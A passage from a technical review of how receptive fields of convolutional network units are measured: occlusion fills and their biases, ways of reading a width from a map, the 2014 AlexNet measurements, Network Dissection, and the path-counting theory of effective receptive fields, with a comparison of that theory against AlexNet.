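The opposite problem affects units that prefer part of their field to be blank. For example, a unit may respond to a lamp in front of a plain wall. Covering part of the wall with noise may lower the activation considerably, so the map marks the wall as important, although a grey patch there would change almost nothing. This makes noise better than grey for measuring the extent of the field, since the wall does lie in a region that can affect the unit. But the noise map is misleading as an explanation of what in the photograph excited the unit.

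A wide blur leaves a small occluder almost uniform, so it behaves much like a local mean. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels averages over an area much wider than an 11-pixel patch.

### Evidence that the fill changes the map

A network learns from photographs, and hardly any of them contain a square of noise or flat grey, so training does little to shape its response to such images. A change in activation may therefore reflect the strangeness of the patch as well as the loss of what it covers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this distortion missingness bias and concludes that the usual ways of simulating missing content cause it and interfere with finding a model's faults. It proposes using transformers, which take in an image as a set of patches and can leave some of them out. A convolutional network can't do this, because its kernels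 need a number at every position.

The alternative is to fill the patch with content that could plausibly have been there. Zintgraf and colleagues average the network's output over many possible fills, each weighted by its probability given the rest of the image. For a hidden unit, in the notation used earlier, the change would be:

*D*(*q*) = *a*(*x*, *p*) − average of *a*(*x* with fill *f* at *q*, *p*) over fills *f*

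The fills can be drawn in two ways. *Marginal sampling* ignores the surroundings and pastes in the patch at the same position from other photographs. *Conditional sampling* draws the patch from a multivariate normal distribution that depends on a border 2 pixels wide around it. A comparison of the two used patches 10 pixels wide and 10 draws per patch, since more draws made no significant difference. On the output of GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier than AlexNet, conditional sampling gave maps that kept closer to the object. Marginal sampling marked as important many pixels that could easily be predicted from their neighbours. The comparison consists of two example images, an ostrich and a saxophone, so it shows that the fill can change a map but not how large the change usually is.

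Their method is also slow. Moving the patch one pixel at a time over a 227-pixel image, with 10 draws at each position, takes 475,240 forward passes, about 89 times as many as the 2014 procedure. They report 20 minutes per image for AlexNet.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, tested six fills on a larger scale. Their method searches each photograph for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident in the right class when the chosen fill replaces all the others. It doesn't slide a patch over the image. Two of the fills came from trained image generators, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN). Another, the local average, used a window of 15 × 15 pixels.

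The maps were scored on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet classifier. The localisation error is the share of photographs for which a box around the marked pixels fails to match the labelled object. The second score, the saliency metric, is better when the box is small and the classifier can still recognise its contents alone. Lower values are better for both scores.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
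|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No map: a box in the centre covering half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The fill matters, but no single fill is best on both scores. The GAN has the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its maps marking only the few parts that the classifier needs, so that a box around them is much smaller than the object. The last row is a reason to be cautious about both scores, because a box in the centre, which ignores both the photograph and the network, beats five of the six fills on each.

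Another of their tests measures the effect of an unnatural patch more directly. They removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in each of the six ways, and recorded the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Scattered gaps should not hide the object, so a drop in confidence suggests that the fill is responsible. Confidence was much lower with the average colour, blur or random colours than with either generator. In their comparison of maps, they suspect that simple fills interfere with the edge-detecting filters in the network's early layers.

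Larger patches raise the same concern. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) slid a 50-pixel patch over images 224 pixels wide and compared ordinary occlusion with a version that corrects for unnatural inputs. In a picture with several objects of the same class, the ordinary map marked one object, while the corrected map marked them all. People who saw both kinds of map also rated the corrected ones higher, though such ratings measure how convincing a map is rather than how accurate it is.

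### Retraining as a test

Another way to deal with unnatural images is to train the network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) ranks the pixels of every image by their supposed importance, removes the top share, and trains a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is right, the new network should be less accurate. Because the test images resemble the training images, the unnatural fill should no longer lower accuracy. The procedure repeats the training five times for each method and each share of pixels, which takes a lot of computation.

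In one such test, *GANMEX* (2020) compared fills for telling pairs of classes apart. Occlusion with content from a GAN did best overall, ahead of methods that replaced pixels with zeros. This agrees with the saliency metric of Chang and colleagues, but the test has weaknesses. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test consistently favours blurry maps. Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing alone raised the score of its own method's maps to match the best. Such a test could therefore score a map that highlights the whole patch higher than a sharper one that highlights only the centre.

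The same experiment shows how much retraining changes what the test measures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy didn't drop for three of the methods until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The original network may well have depended on some of those pixels, but a new one could learn to do without them.

### What carries over to hidden units

Zintgraf et al. and Chang et al. compare fills only on classifiers' outputs. Zintgraf et al. also map hidden layers of GoogLeNet, but they use only conditional sampling as the fill and average over all positions of a feature map, so the result isn't the receptive field of a unit at a single position.

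The general concern about unnatural images also applies to hidden units, because an unnatural patch can change a classifier's prediction only by changing their activations. It probably matters most in deep layers. A conv1 unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, so its response to any fill follows directly from its kernel. The effect of an unnatural patch on a pool5 unit is much harder to predict, because the unit combines the results of five convolutional layers.

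Retraining can't be used to measure the receptive field of a unit in the original network. A newly trained network has different weights, and nothing ensures that its unit 37, for example, responds to the same things as the original unit 37.

Zintgraf and colleagues point out that when the fill is generated by conditional sampling, a pixel counts as important only if it affects the output and is hard to predict from its neighbours. That suits explaining a classifier, where the interest is in information the network couldn't have obtained elsewhere in the image, but a receptive field should include every pixel that drives the unit, whether or not it is predictable. If the occluder covers 11 pixels of a long straight edge, a good generator would redraw the edge, the activation would stay the same, and the map would show no dependence on the feature the unit detects. Generated fills may therefore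 make fields look smaller than they are when the occluder is small.

Without a direct comparison of fills on hidden units, the best safeguard is to map a sample of units with at least two fills, such as grey and noise, which tend to fail in different places. Each extra fill requires repeating the whole sweep for those units. Showing the network the occluder alone on a grey background also helps. If a unit responds to that, some of the changes in its map come from the occluder itself.

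### An occluder with soft edges

A recent alternative is an occluder without a sharp border. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used one in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, a study of the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice. They trained a model to match images with recordings of about 10,000 neurons per animal, then slid the occluder over the images to find which parts affected the model's internal representation of them.

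Their occluder fades out from its centre. Each pixel is a mixture of the original image and the local mean, with the share of the mean given by a Gaussian:

*G* = exp(−*r*² / 2σ²), with σ = 4 pixels

Here *r* is the distance from the occluder's centre. The mean replaces the central pixel completely, makes up 61% of the value of a pixel 4 pixels away and 14% of one 8 pixels away, and has no effect outside a window 25 pixels wide. In total, the occluder replaces the equivalent of about 100 whole pixels, the same as a hard-edged square of 10 × 10. It moves 2 pixels at a time, which gives about 34 × 135 = 4,590 positions on the paper's images of 68 × 270 pixels.

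Wang and colleagues chose this shape to avoid artificial edges that might disturb the model. Filling it with the local mean also preserves the area's brightness, so the occluder is much less conspicuous than a grey or noisy square. They ran the procedure five times with identical parameters and averaged the maps for stability. Since nothing in the occluder is random, the repeats can differ only if the model behaves randomly. Repeats would be more useful with a noise fill that used a new pattern each time.

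They call the result a receptive field map, but it records the change in the model's whole feature map rather than in a single neuron or unit. They also spread each change back over the area of the Gaussian, which causes the second blur that Bair objected to. They mark the regions where the map exceeds 0.6 of its range and report an average size of 148 pixels. Even if the model depended on a single point, the two blurs would produce a region of about 103 pixels if the change were proportional to how far the occluder replaced that point, or about 77 pixels if it grew with the square of that share. Much of the reported size could therefore come from the occluder. To use the same soft patch on a convolutional unit, one would record the activation at a fixed position and credit each change to the patch's central pixel, which leaves only the first blur.

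## From a discrepancy map to a size: how measured fields compare with theoretical ones

An averaged discrepancy map usually fades gradually around its peak, so it has no natural edge. Measuring the field's size in pixels requires choosing where the field ends, and this choice can more than double the measured size for the same map.

### Three ways to read a width

There are three common ways to turn a map into a width:

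- *Threshold:* keep every pixel where the map exceeds a fixed fraction of its peak, such as 50%, and measure how wide the remaining region is.
- *Share of the mass:* add up all the values in the map, which gives its mass, and find the circle around the centre that contains a given share of the total, such as 90%. The circle's diameter is the width.
- *Fitted Gaussian:* fit a bell-shaped surface to the map and report a multiple of its standard deviation, σ.

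A map that is exactly Gaussian and equally wide in every direction shows how far the answers differ. At distance *r* from the centre, its value is:

*F*(*r*) = *A* exp(−*r*² / 2σ²)

A Gaussian map with peak *A* and standard deviation σ falls to a fraction *f* of its peak at *r* = σ√(2 ln(1/*f*)). The values inside that radius sum to 2πσ²*A*(1 − *f*), and the whole map sums to 2πσ²*A*, so the circle contains a share 1 − *f* of the mass. For this shape, a threshold at 10% of the peak gives the same width as a circle containing 90% of the mass. For other shapes, the two widths can differ greatly.

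The table uses σ = 20 pixels and a theoretical field of 195 pixels, as at pool5. The last column adds 2% of the original peak to every pixel of the field. Maps of absolute changes often have a floor like this.

| Rule | Width in units of σ | Width in pixels | Width in pixels with the 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 50% of the peak | 2.35 | 47 | 48 |
| Threshold at 10% of the peak | 4.29 | 86 | 89 |
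| Threshold at 1% of the peak | 6.07 | 121 | 195 (the whole field) |
| Circle with 50% of the mass | 2.35 | 47 | 57 |
| Circle with 90% of the mass | 4.29 | 86 | 166 |
| Fitted Gaussian plus a constant, 2σ to each side | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| σ computed from the map's variance, 2σ to each side | 4 | 80 | 129 |

Even without the floor, the widths run from 47 to 121 pixels, or from 24% to 62% of the theoretical field. The floor hardly affects the widths at the higher thresholds, but it nearly doubles the width of the circle containing 90% of the mass. The floor is low, but it covers about 38,000 pixels and so makes up 23% of the total mass.

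Thresholds have a different weakness because they depend on a single point, the map's highest value. If noise raises that value by 20%, the width at half the peak shrinks from 47 pixels to 40. Light smoothing reduces this error but also widens the map slightly. A fitted Gaussian uses all the values, so a single spike affects it less, but its σ means little if the map has two separate peaks or a ring.

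Reducing a region to one number also requires choosing a definition of size. A circle 47 pixels across has the same area as a square with sides of 42 pixels, so its size could be given as 47 or 42. The difference is larger for elongated fields. An ellipse of the same area that is twice as long as it is wide measures 67 by 33 pixels. The square of equal area still has sides of 42 pixels, but the smallest enclosing square aligned with the ellipse's axes has sides of 67.

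For a new measurement, it seems sensible to subtract the floor and report the widths at 50% and 10% of the peak. For a Gaussian, the width at 10% is 1.8 times the width at 50%. A much higher ratio means that weak influence extends unusually far or that some of the floor remains.

### The sizes measured in 2014

Zhou and colleagues give average field sizes for five layers, including conv3. They assume that the fields are square and report the side length in pixels. The five layers together have 1,376 units in each network.

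| Layer | Theoretical size | Places-CNN | ImageNet-CNN | Share of theoretical width (Places / ImageNet) | Share of theoretical area (Places / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% / 94% | 88% / 89% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% / 55% | 31% / 30% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% / 52% | 28% / 27% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% / 46% | 21% / 21% |
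| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% / 36% | 14% / 13% |

The measured fields grow with depth, but much more slowly than the theoretical ones. From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width increases tenfold and the measured width fourfold. In Places-CNN, conv3 adds 15 pixels to the measured width and 32 to the theoretical width. The corresponding figures are 8 and 32 for conv4, and 12 and 64 for conv5 and pool5 together. According to the theory of the effective receptive field, the subject of the next section, this pattern arises because influence is concentrated near the centre of the field.

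At pool1, the average measured size plus the spread is 17.8 + 1.6 = 19.4 pixels, which exceeds the theoretical limit of 19 pixels. Either the sizes are distributed unevenly around the average, or some measured fields exceed the limit. Blur from an 11-pixel occluder could cause the latter, so the true average at pool1 may be less than 94% of the theoretical size.

Zhou and colleagues don't define the spreads, which are presumably standard deviations across a layer's units. In Places-CNN, the spread grows from 9% of the average at pool1 to 28% at pool5, so although the average pool5 field is 72 pixels, many units have fields near 50 or 90. One likely reason is that pool5 units respond to things of different sizes. For example, nine pool5 units in Places-CNN respond to people, but each unit responds to people at a different scale or doing something different.

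### What a width of 72 pixels could mean

The 2014 text doesn't explain how the maps were converted to sizes. It mentions thresholds for marking active regions in photographs, but doesn't give their values, and it mentions no threshold for measuring a field. Fu's script links to a file released by Zhou and colleagues, *pytorch_generate_unitsegments.py*. As its name suggests, the file produces image segments with PyTorch, a software library released about two years after the study. It therefore can't be the program that produced the 2014 sizes, though it may keep some of the original rules. Fu's own script returns a map, and the user must work out the width from it.

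The missing rule matters most for the claim that deep fields are "much smaller" than theoretical ones. Suppose that the average pool5 map in Places-CNN is Gaussian and that the 72 pixels are its width at some threshold. The threshold then determines how much influence lies outside the reported square:

| Assumed threshold | σ in pixels | Share of the mass inside the 72-pixel square | Width at 1% of the peak, in pixels |
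|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the peak | 31 | 58% | 186 |
| 10% of the peak | 17 | 94% | 102 |
| 1% of the peak | 12 | 99.5% | 72 |

The published figure is compatible with a threshold of either 50% or 1%. At 50%, over 40% of the unit's total sensitivity would come from outside the square, and weak influence would reach almost to the edge of the theoretical field. At 1%, pixels outside the square would hardly affect the unit.

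The comparison between layers depends less on the choice of rule. For Gaussian maps, each rule multiplies σ by a fixed number, so changing the rule would change the sizes at pool2 and pool5 by the same factor. The measured width roughly doubles between these layers, while the theoretical width nearly triples. This difference in growth holds under any of the rules, as long as Zhou and colleagues used the same one throughout and the maps have similar shapes.

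### Two tasks, nearly the same sizes

The two networks' averages differ by at most 1.7 pixels. If the spreads are standard deviations over all 256 pool5 units, the difference between the two pool5 averages has a standard error of about 1.8 pixels, so chance could easily produce a gap of 1.7 pixels. The other layers show no clear difference either.

This is a little surprising, because the late layers of the two networks respond most strongly to different kinds of images. When people labelled the units, Zhou and colleagues found more units for whole objects and scenes in Places-CNN, and more for object parts and for simple elements and colours in ImageNet-CNN. Training on a different task evidently changed what the units respond to but not the average size of the region they use.

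The simplest explanation is that the shared architecture largely determines the size. Kernel widths and strides set the theoretical limit and determine how many paths lead from each pixel to a unit. But similar field sizes might also suit both tasks, since a lamp in a photograph of a bedroom may take up about as many pixels as a dog's head in a photograph of a dog. The measurement could also hide a difference between the networks, because both sets of maps include the same blur from the occluder and similar errors in alignment. It has some sensitivity, though, since it shows large differences between units of the same layer.

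Comparing two networks with the same architecture can't separate these explanations. A third network with the same layers and random weights would show how large the fields are before training. Cichy and colleagues built such a network but used it for comparisons with brain recordings. Training networks with different kernel sizes on the same photographs would also help. If the measured fields grew with kernel size, that would support the architectural explanation.

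### Precise location is not a small field

More evidence comes from Long and colleagues, who studied how precisely a network's features locate things in an image. Their network was trained on ImageNet and had nearly the same architecture. In their work, a feature is the set of activations of all units in a layer at one position.

In one test, they picked a feature at random, found the most similar features in other photographs, and averaged the full square of image beneath each one. The averages showed similar colours specifically in the centres of the squares. If the features depended equally on the whole theoretical field, there would be no obvious reason for the centres to match better than the edges.

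They also trained classifiers to recognise keypoints, such as a cat's nose or left eye, from the feature nearest to each point. Accuracy averaged over 20 object categories was 56% with conv4 features and 54% with conv5 features. SIFT, a hand-designed description of an image patch, reached its best accuracy of 51% at a radius of 40 pixels. It fell to 48% at a radius of 80, where the patch is about as wide as the theoretical field at conv5. If conv5 features had mixed everything in their 163-pixel fields, their accuracy might have fallen similarly.

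Long and colleagues then ran the classifiers for a cat's nose and left eye at every pixel near the true location and recorded where the response was strongest. In many cases, the classifiers located the keypoint more precisely than the 16-pixel spacing of the features.

These results fit well with small measured fields, but they don't give a field's width. A 70-pixel-wide template of a whole face also matches best at one exact position, so it can locate a nose to within a few pixels while using the entire face. The keypoint test shows that the features keep information about position within their fields. A conv4 feature also combines 384 units, so its precision may be better than that of any single unit. Occlusion measures more directly how far a unit's dependence extends.

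### Cutting out regions for people to label

Zhou and colleagues measured the fields to help find out what each unit responds to. They combined each unit's field with its feature map to mark the part of a photograph that activated the unit, then showed these segments to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

For each unit, a worker saw the 60 segmented images that activated it most strongly. The worker named their common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six categories, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. As a check, workers also had to reject three images that didn't belong to the unit before they could submit their answers. A unit's precision is the share of its images that fitted the theme. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a precision above 75%, and only these units are included in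 the comparison of categories.

The size of the segments can influence the labels. If the segments for a lamp unit are too large, they include the bedside table and part of the wall, and a worker may name the furniture or the room. If they are too small, the worker sees only a pale curved surface and may call it a texture. An error in the measured fields could therefore make a layer seem to respond to simpler or more complex things than it does. Zhou and colleagues don't report how the labels change with segment size.

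Cichy and colleagues define their segments by cutting off the summed fields in one photograph at half their maximum, so this cut-off doesn't measure the size of a single field. Suppose a pool5 unit has a Gaussian field with σ = 20 pixels. If only one copy of the unit is active, the marked region is 47 pixels wide. If two neighbouring copies, 32 pixels apart, are equally active, the region is about 67 pixels wide along the line between them, although neither copy's field has changed.

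### Network Dissection and the move to activation maps

Later work from the same group located units without occlusion. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared each unit's activations with images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials and textures. The procedure works as follows:

1. Run all the labelled images through the network and record each unit's feature maps.
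2. For each unit, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. Place each original value at the centre of its receptive field.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the unit's level.
5. Compare the marked area with the area of each labelled concept.

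The comparison score is the *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the relevant images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. Even a good match can score low because the marked areas are small. If a unit's marks covered 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covered 5%, the highest possible score would be 0.1.

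The main advantage of network dissection over occlusion is scale. It needs only one forward pass per image to cover every unit in the network, whereas occlusion can take about 100,000 passes for a single pool5 unit. The labels come from a fixed list of 1,197 concepts, so scores are comparable between networks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that human evaluation doesn't scale to larger networks such as ResNet. This is a reason to replace the human labellers, but the amount of computation needed for occlusion would have become a problem too.

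The drawback is that the marked area shows where copies of the unit are strongly active and no longer measures what the unit depends on. In AlexNet, conv5 positions are 16 pixels apart. If a single copy is active and its neighbours are at zero, the enlarged map falls to zero 16 pixels away on each side, so the marked area is narrower than 32 pixels. If the activation is twice the unit's level, the area is 16 pixels wide along each axis. Its width would be the same whether the unit depended on 20 pixels or 100. For comparison, the measured fields average 60 pixels at conv4 and over 70 at pool5.

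The method uses only the centre of the receptive field, which it takes from the theoretical field. If a unit mainly depends on pixels to the left of that centre, its marks appear too far to the right. The method can also miss context. A unit might respond to boats only when there is water around them, but the activation map would mark the boat whether or not the unit depended on the water. An occlusion map could show that covering the water lowers the activation.

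To check their labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered units for which raters had agreed with the labels from the 2014 study. At conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. At conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low conv1 figure for automatic labels to the limited range of colours and textures in their list. These results test the labels more than the highlighted regions, so they don't show whether enlarged activation maps or occlusion fields mark the right region more accurately.

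This approach also requires choosing a threshold. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, mark the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, so the areas in the two studies aren't directly comparable. The discrepancy is larger in DNNBrain's documentation, where two examples enlarge the feature maps of the same AlexNet conv5 unit but use thresholds of 0.95 (*dnn_rf_us*) and 0.50 (*Empirical Map*). The *Empirical Map* page calls its result an empirical receptive field, which users can produce with either occlusion or enlarged activation maps. Reports of a size from this tool should therefore state both the method and the threshold.

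## Why influence concentrates near the centre: the effective receptive field

Luo and colleagues offer an explanation of why the measured fields grow so slowly with depth, and it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Many chains of kernels connect a unit to a pixel near the middle of its theoretical field, and very few connect it to a pixel at the edge. The imbalance grows with every layer, so deep units depend mostly on the middle of their fields.

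### Influence as a gradient

Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence on a unit as the partial derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel. If raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.05, the derivative is about 5.

A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels. The experimenter sets the gradient to 1 at one position of the unit's feature map and to 0 at every other position, then propagates it down to the image with backpropagation, the algorithm used in training. Occlusion needs thousands of forward passes to map the same image.

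In a network made only of convolutions, the derivatives depend on the weights alone. Once the network includes ReLUs, they also depend on the image, so most of the results are averages over many inputs.

### Counting paths

The simplest case is a stack of convolutional layers with a stride of 1, one channel each, no ReLU, and weights that all equal 1. The derivative for a pixel is then the number of paths from it to the unit. The table shows the number of paths for a single row of pixels and kernels of width 3.

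| Layers | Paths from each pixel in the row |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 |

Each number is the sum of up to three neighbouring numbers in the row above, because each position feeds three positions of the next layer. With square kernels, a pixel's count is the product of its counts along the two axes. After three layers, the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 paths and each corner pixel has one. The middle 3 × 3 pixels cover 18% of the field but have 361 of the 729 paths, or about half.

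The contrast grows quickly with depth. After 20 layers, the row is 41 pixels wide, and the middle pixel has about 377 million paths, while each end pixel still has one.

### From path counts to a Gaussian

Moving the gradient down one layer convolves it with that layer's kernel, so *n* layers amount to *n* repeated convolutions. For kernels of width *k* with equal weights, the path counts are the coefficients of this polynomial:

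(1 + *z* + *z*² + … + *z*^(*k*−1))^*n*

With *k* = 3 and *n* = 3, it expands to 1 + 3*z* + 6*z*² + 7*z*³ + 6*z*⁴ + 3*z*⁵ + *z*⁶, which matches the last row of the table. With *k* = 2, the coefficients are binomial, such as 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 for four layers. These approach a Gaussian curve as *n* grows, and so do the coefficients for wider kernels.

Probability theory gives the width of this curve. Imagine following a random path down from the unit. At each layer, the path moves to one of *k* neighbouring positions with equal probability, so the pixel it reaches depends on the sum of *n* independent steps. The central limit theorem says that such a sum is approximately Gaussian when *n* is large. One step has a variance of (*k*² − 1) / 12, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation is:

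σ = √(*n*(*k*² − 1) / 12)

The theoretical width is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1, which grows in proportion to *n*, while σ grows only with √*n*. As a share of the theoretical width, the effective field therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*. For kernels 3 wide, the numbers are:

| Layers | Theoretical width (pixels) | σ (pixels) | Width at half the peak (pixels) | Share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
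| 5 | 11 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 39% |
| 20 | 41 | 3.7 | 8.6 | 21% |
| 80 | 161 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 11% |

Kernels with unequal weights follow the same rule as long as the weights are positive. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights can be treated as the probabilities of the different steps. Unequal weights change the variance of a step, but σ still grows in proportion to √*n*. The variance is greatest when all the weight is at the kernel's corners, which for *k* = 3 makes σ 22% larger than with equal weights.

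Luo and colleagues tried a milder version of this idea by initialising each kernel with larger weights towards its edges. In a few runs on CIFAR-10 the network trained 30% faster, but the benefit wasn't always significant.

### Random weights and ReLUs

Real kernels also have negative weights, so the contributions of different paths can cancel. Luo and colleagues handle this for untrained networks, whose weights are random with an average of zero. The gradient at each pixel then also averages zero, so they calculate its variance instead. At each layer, the variance at a position is a constant times the sum of the variances at the positions it feeds. This is the same calculation as counting paths, so the variance has the same Gaussian shape and σ.

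The typical size of a gradient is the square root of its variance, and the square root of a Gaussian curve is another Gaussian that is √2 times as wide. A map of average absolute gradients from a random network should therefore be about 41% wider than the formula gives, though its width still grows with √*n*.

A ReLU passes the gradient where its input is positive and blocks it elsewhere. To account for this, the theory assumes that the inputs are symmetrical around zero and the pattern of blocked positions is independent of both the weights and the gradients arriving from above. Each ReLU layer then multiplies the gradient's variance by a constant, which leaves the shape of the field unchanged. The paper gives this constant as 1/4. Under its assumptions it should be 1/2, the mean square of a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the result holds for any constant.

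### Where trained networks depart from the theory

The independence assumption is least plausible for the images that occlusion studies use. In the images that activate a unit most, the lower layers respond strongly to the features the unit detects, so the positions that pass on the gradient follow the layout of those features. The gradient for one photograph can therefore be patchy or lopsided even if the average over many is smooth.

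Trained weights are far from random. The theory does not fully cover trained kernels with negative weights, though Luo and colleagues report that its implications held reasonably well in practice. The Gaussian limit also requires many layers with similar kernels, whereas AlexNet has only eight layers up to pool5, with varying kernels and strides.

The assumption of equal weights may be more realistic than it seems. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) split the 3 × 3 kernels of VGG11, a network with eight convolutional layers, into nine patterns that range from constant to rapidly alternating. After training on ImageNet, smooth patterns dominated in every layer except the first. After training on CIFAR-10, they dominated only in layers 2 to 6. Neighbouring weights in a smooth kernel are similar, so the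 kernel is closer to one with equal weights than to one with random weights. But a smooth kernel can still have larger weights on one side, which can shift a unit's field away from the theoretical centre.

Tomasini and colleagues also describe a network in which influence doesn't concentrate. Its kernels are 2 wide and move 2 positions at a time, so they never overlap. Each pixel has only one path to the unit, and if the weights are equal, all pixels in the field count equally, however many layers there are. The concentration therefore depends on overlap between neighbouring kernels. In AlexNet, neighbouring windows overlap in every layer up to pool5, because the kernel or pooling window is wider than the stride.

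### Tests on untrained networks

To test the theory, Luo and colleagues computed the effective fields of stacks of 3 × 3 kernels with equal weights, with random weights, and with random weights and ReLUs. The first two gave clearly Gaussian fields, and the third gave nearly Gaussian ones. With ReLUs, the activation at the chosen position is often exactly zero, which makes the gradient zero everywhere, but averaging over many runs makes the field's shape visible.

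They then measured how the field's size changes with depth. They counted a pixel as part of the field if its value exceeded 4.55% of the value at the centre, and took the square root of the number of such pixels as the size. They describe this cut-off as two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5σ, so the sizes they report should be about 4.4σ.

On logarithmic axes, the line fitted to the effective field's size against depth had a slope of 0.56, compared with 0.5 in theory. At that slope, doubling the number of layers makes the field 1.47 times as wide, instead of 1.41 times. The effective field's share of the theoretical field had a slope of −0.43, compared with −0.5. This second slope adds little evidence because the theoretical width grows almost in proportion to depth, so the slope for the share must be about 1 lower than the slope for the size.

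### Strides, dilation and skip connections

A stride widens the effective field because each step in a later layer covers more pixels. Dilation also widens it, by leaving gaps between the weights of a kernel. With a dilation factor of 4, neighbouring weights apply to positions 4 apart. In a 15-layer network, Luo and colleagues replaced three layers with either stride-2 layers or layers dilated by factors of 2, 4 and 8. Both changes made the effective field much larger.

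If the kernels were 3 wide, the formula gives σ = 3.2 pixels for the original network and 8 pixels for the dilated one, while the theoretical width increases only from 31 to 53 pixels. The dilated network's field also looked square instead of round. The three dilated layers would supply 56 of the total variance of 64, and three steps are probably too few to produce a Gaussian profile. The product of two flat-topped profiles is closer to a square than the round shape that two Gaussians produce.

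Skip connections have the opposite effect. Each one adds the input of one or more layers directly to their output, so influence that passes through it doesn't spread sideways. If half the influence goes through the skip connection at each layer, the variance halves and σ falls by 29%, although the theoretical field stays the same. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, leaves the Gaussian shape unchanged.

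### How training changes the field

Path counting describes an untrained network. Luo and colleagues also compared the effective receptive fields of two ResNets, which rely heavily on skip connections, before and after training.

The first network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, with 89% accuracy. It had 17 residual blocks, no pooling and no strides. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its effective field grew considerably in training but still covered only part of the image. The formula suggests that this is because σ is small. For a plain stack of 36 layers with 3-wide kernels, which has about the same theoretical width, σ is about 5 pixels, so the edge of the image lies more than 3σ from its centre. Skip connections reduce σ further.

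The second network labelled each pixel in CamVid, a set of street scenes. It had 16 residual blocks and four strides of 2, which gave it a theoretical field of 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards. It grew from 20% to about 30% of the theoretical width, or from 3% to about 7% of the area.

The 2014 occlusion study doesn't compare random and trained weights. These networks allow that comparison, though for different architectures and a different measure of influence. Training enlarged the field substantially in both networks, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the size of a trained unit's field, even if it determines the size before training.

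### The formula applied to AlexNet

Luo and colleagues cite the 2014 study but don't compare their theory with its measured sizes. The comparison below is a new calculation, not a published result. The cumulative stride converts each layer's steps into pixels, so each layer adds this much variance:

added variance = (*k*² − 1) / 12 × (cumulative stride before the layer)²

This is (121 − 1) / 12 × 1² = 10 for conv1 and (9 − 1) / 12 × 4² ≈ 10.7 for pool1. The same formula applies to the remaining layers.

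| Layer | Added variance | Total variance | σ (pixels) | Width at half the peak (pixels) | Occlusion size in Places-CNN (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | – | – |
| pool1 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 11 | 17.8 |
| conv2 | 128 | 148.7 | 12.2 | 29 | – |
| pool2 | 42.7 | 191.3 | 13.8 | 33 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 170.7 | 362.0 | 19.0 | 45 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 170.7 | 532.7 | 23.1 | 54 | 60.0 |
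| conv5 | 170.7 | 703.3 | 26.5 | 62 | – |
| pool5 | 170.7 | 874.0 | 29.6 | 70 | 72.0 |

The four layers from conv3 upwards supply 78% of the variance at pool5, and conv1 only about 1%.

From pool2 upwards, the measured sizes exceed the calculated widths by 3% to 16%. This close match is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the half-height width was chosen here after seeing the measured sizes, and Zhou and colleagues don't say how they defined size. A width of four standard deviations would be just as reasonable, and it gives 118 pixels at pool5 instead of 70.

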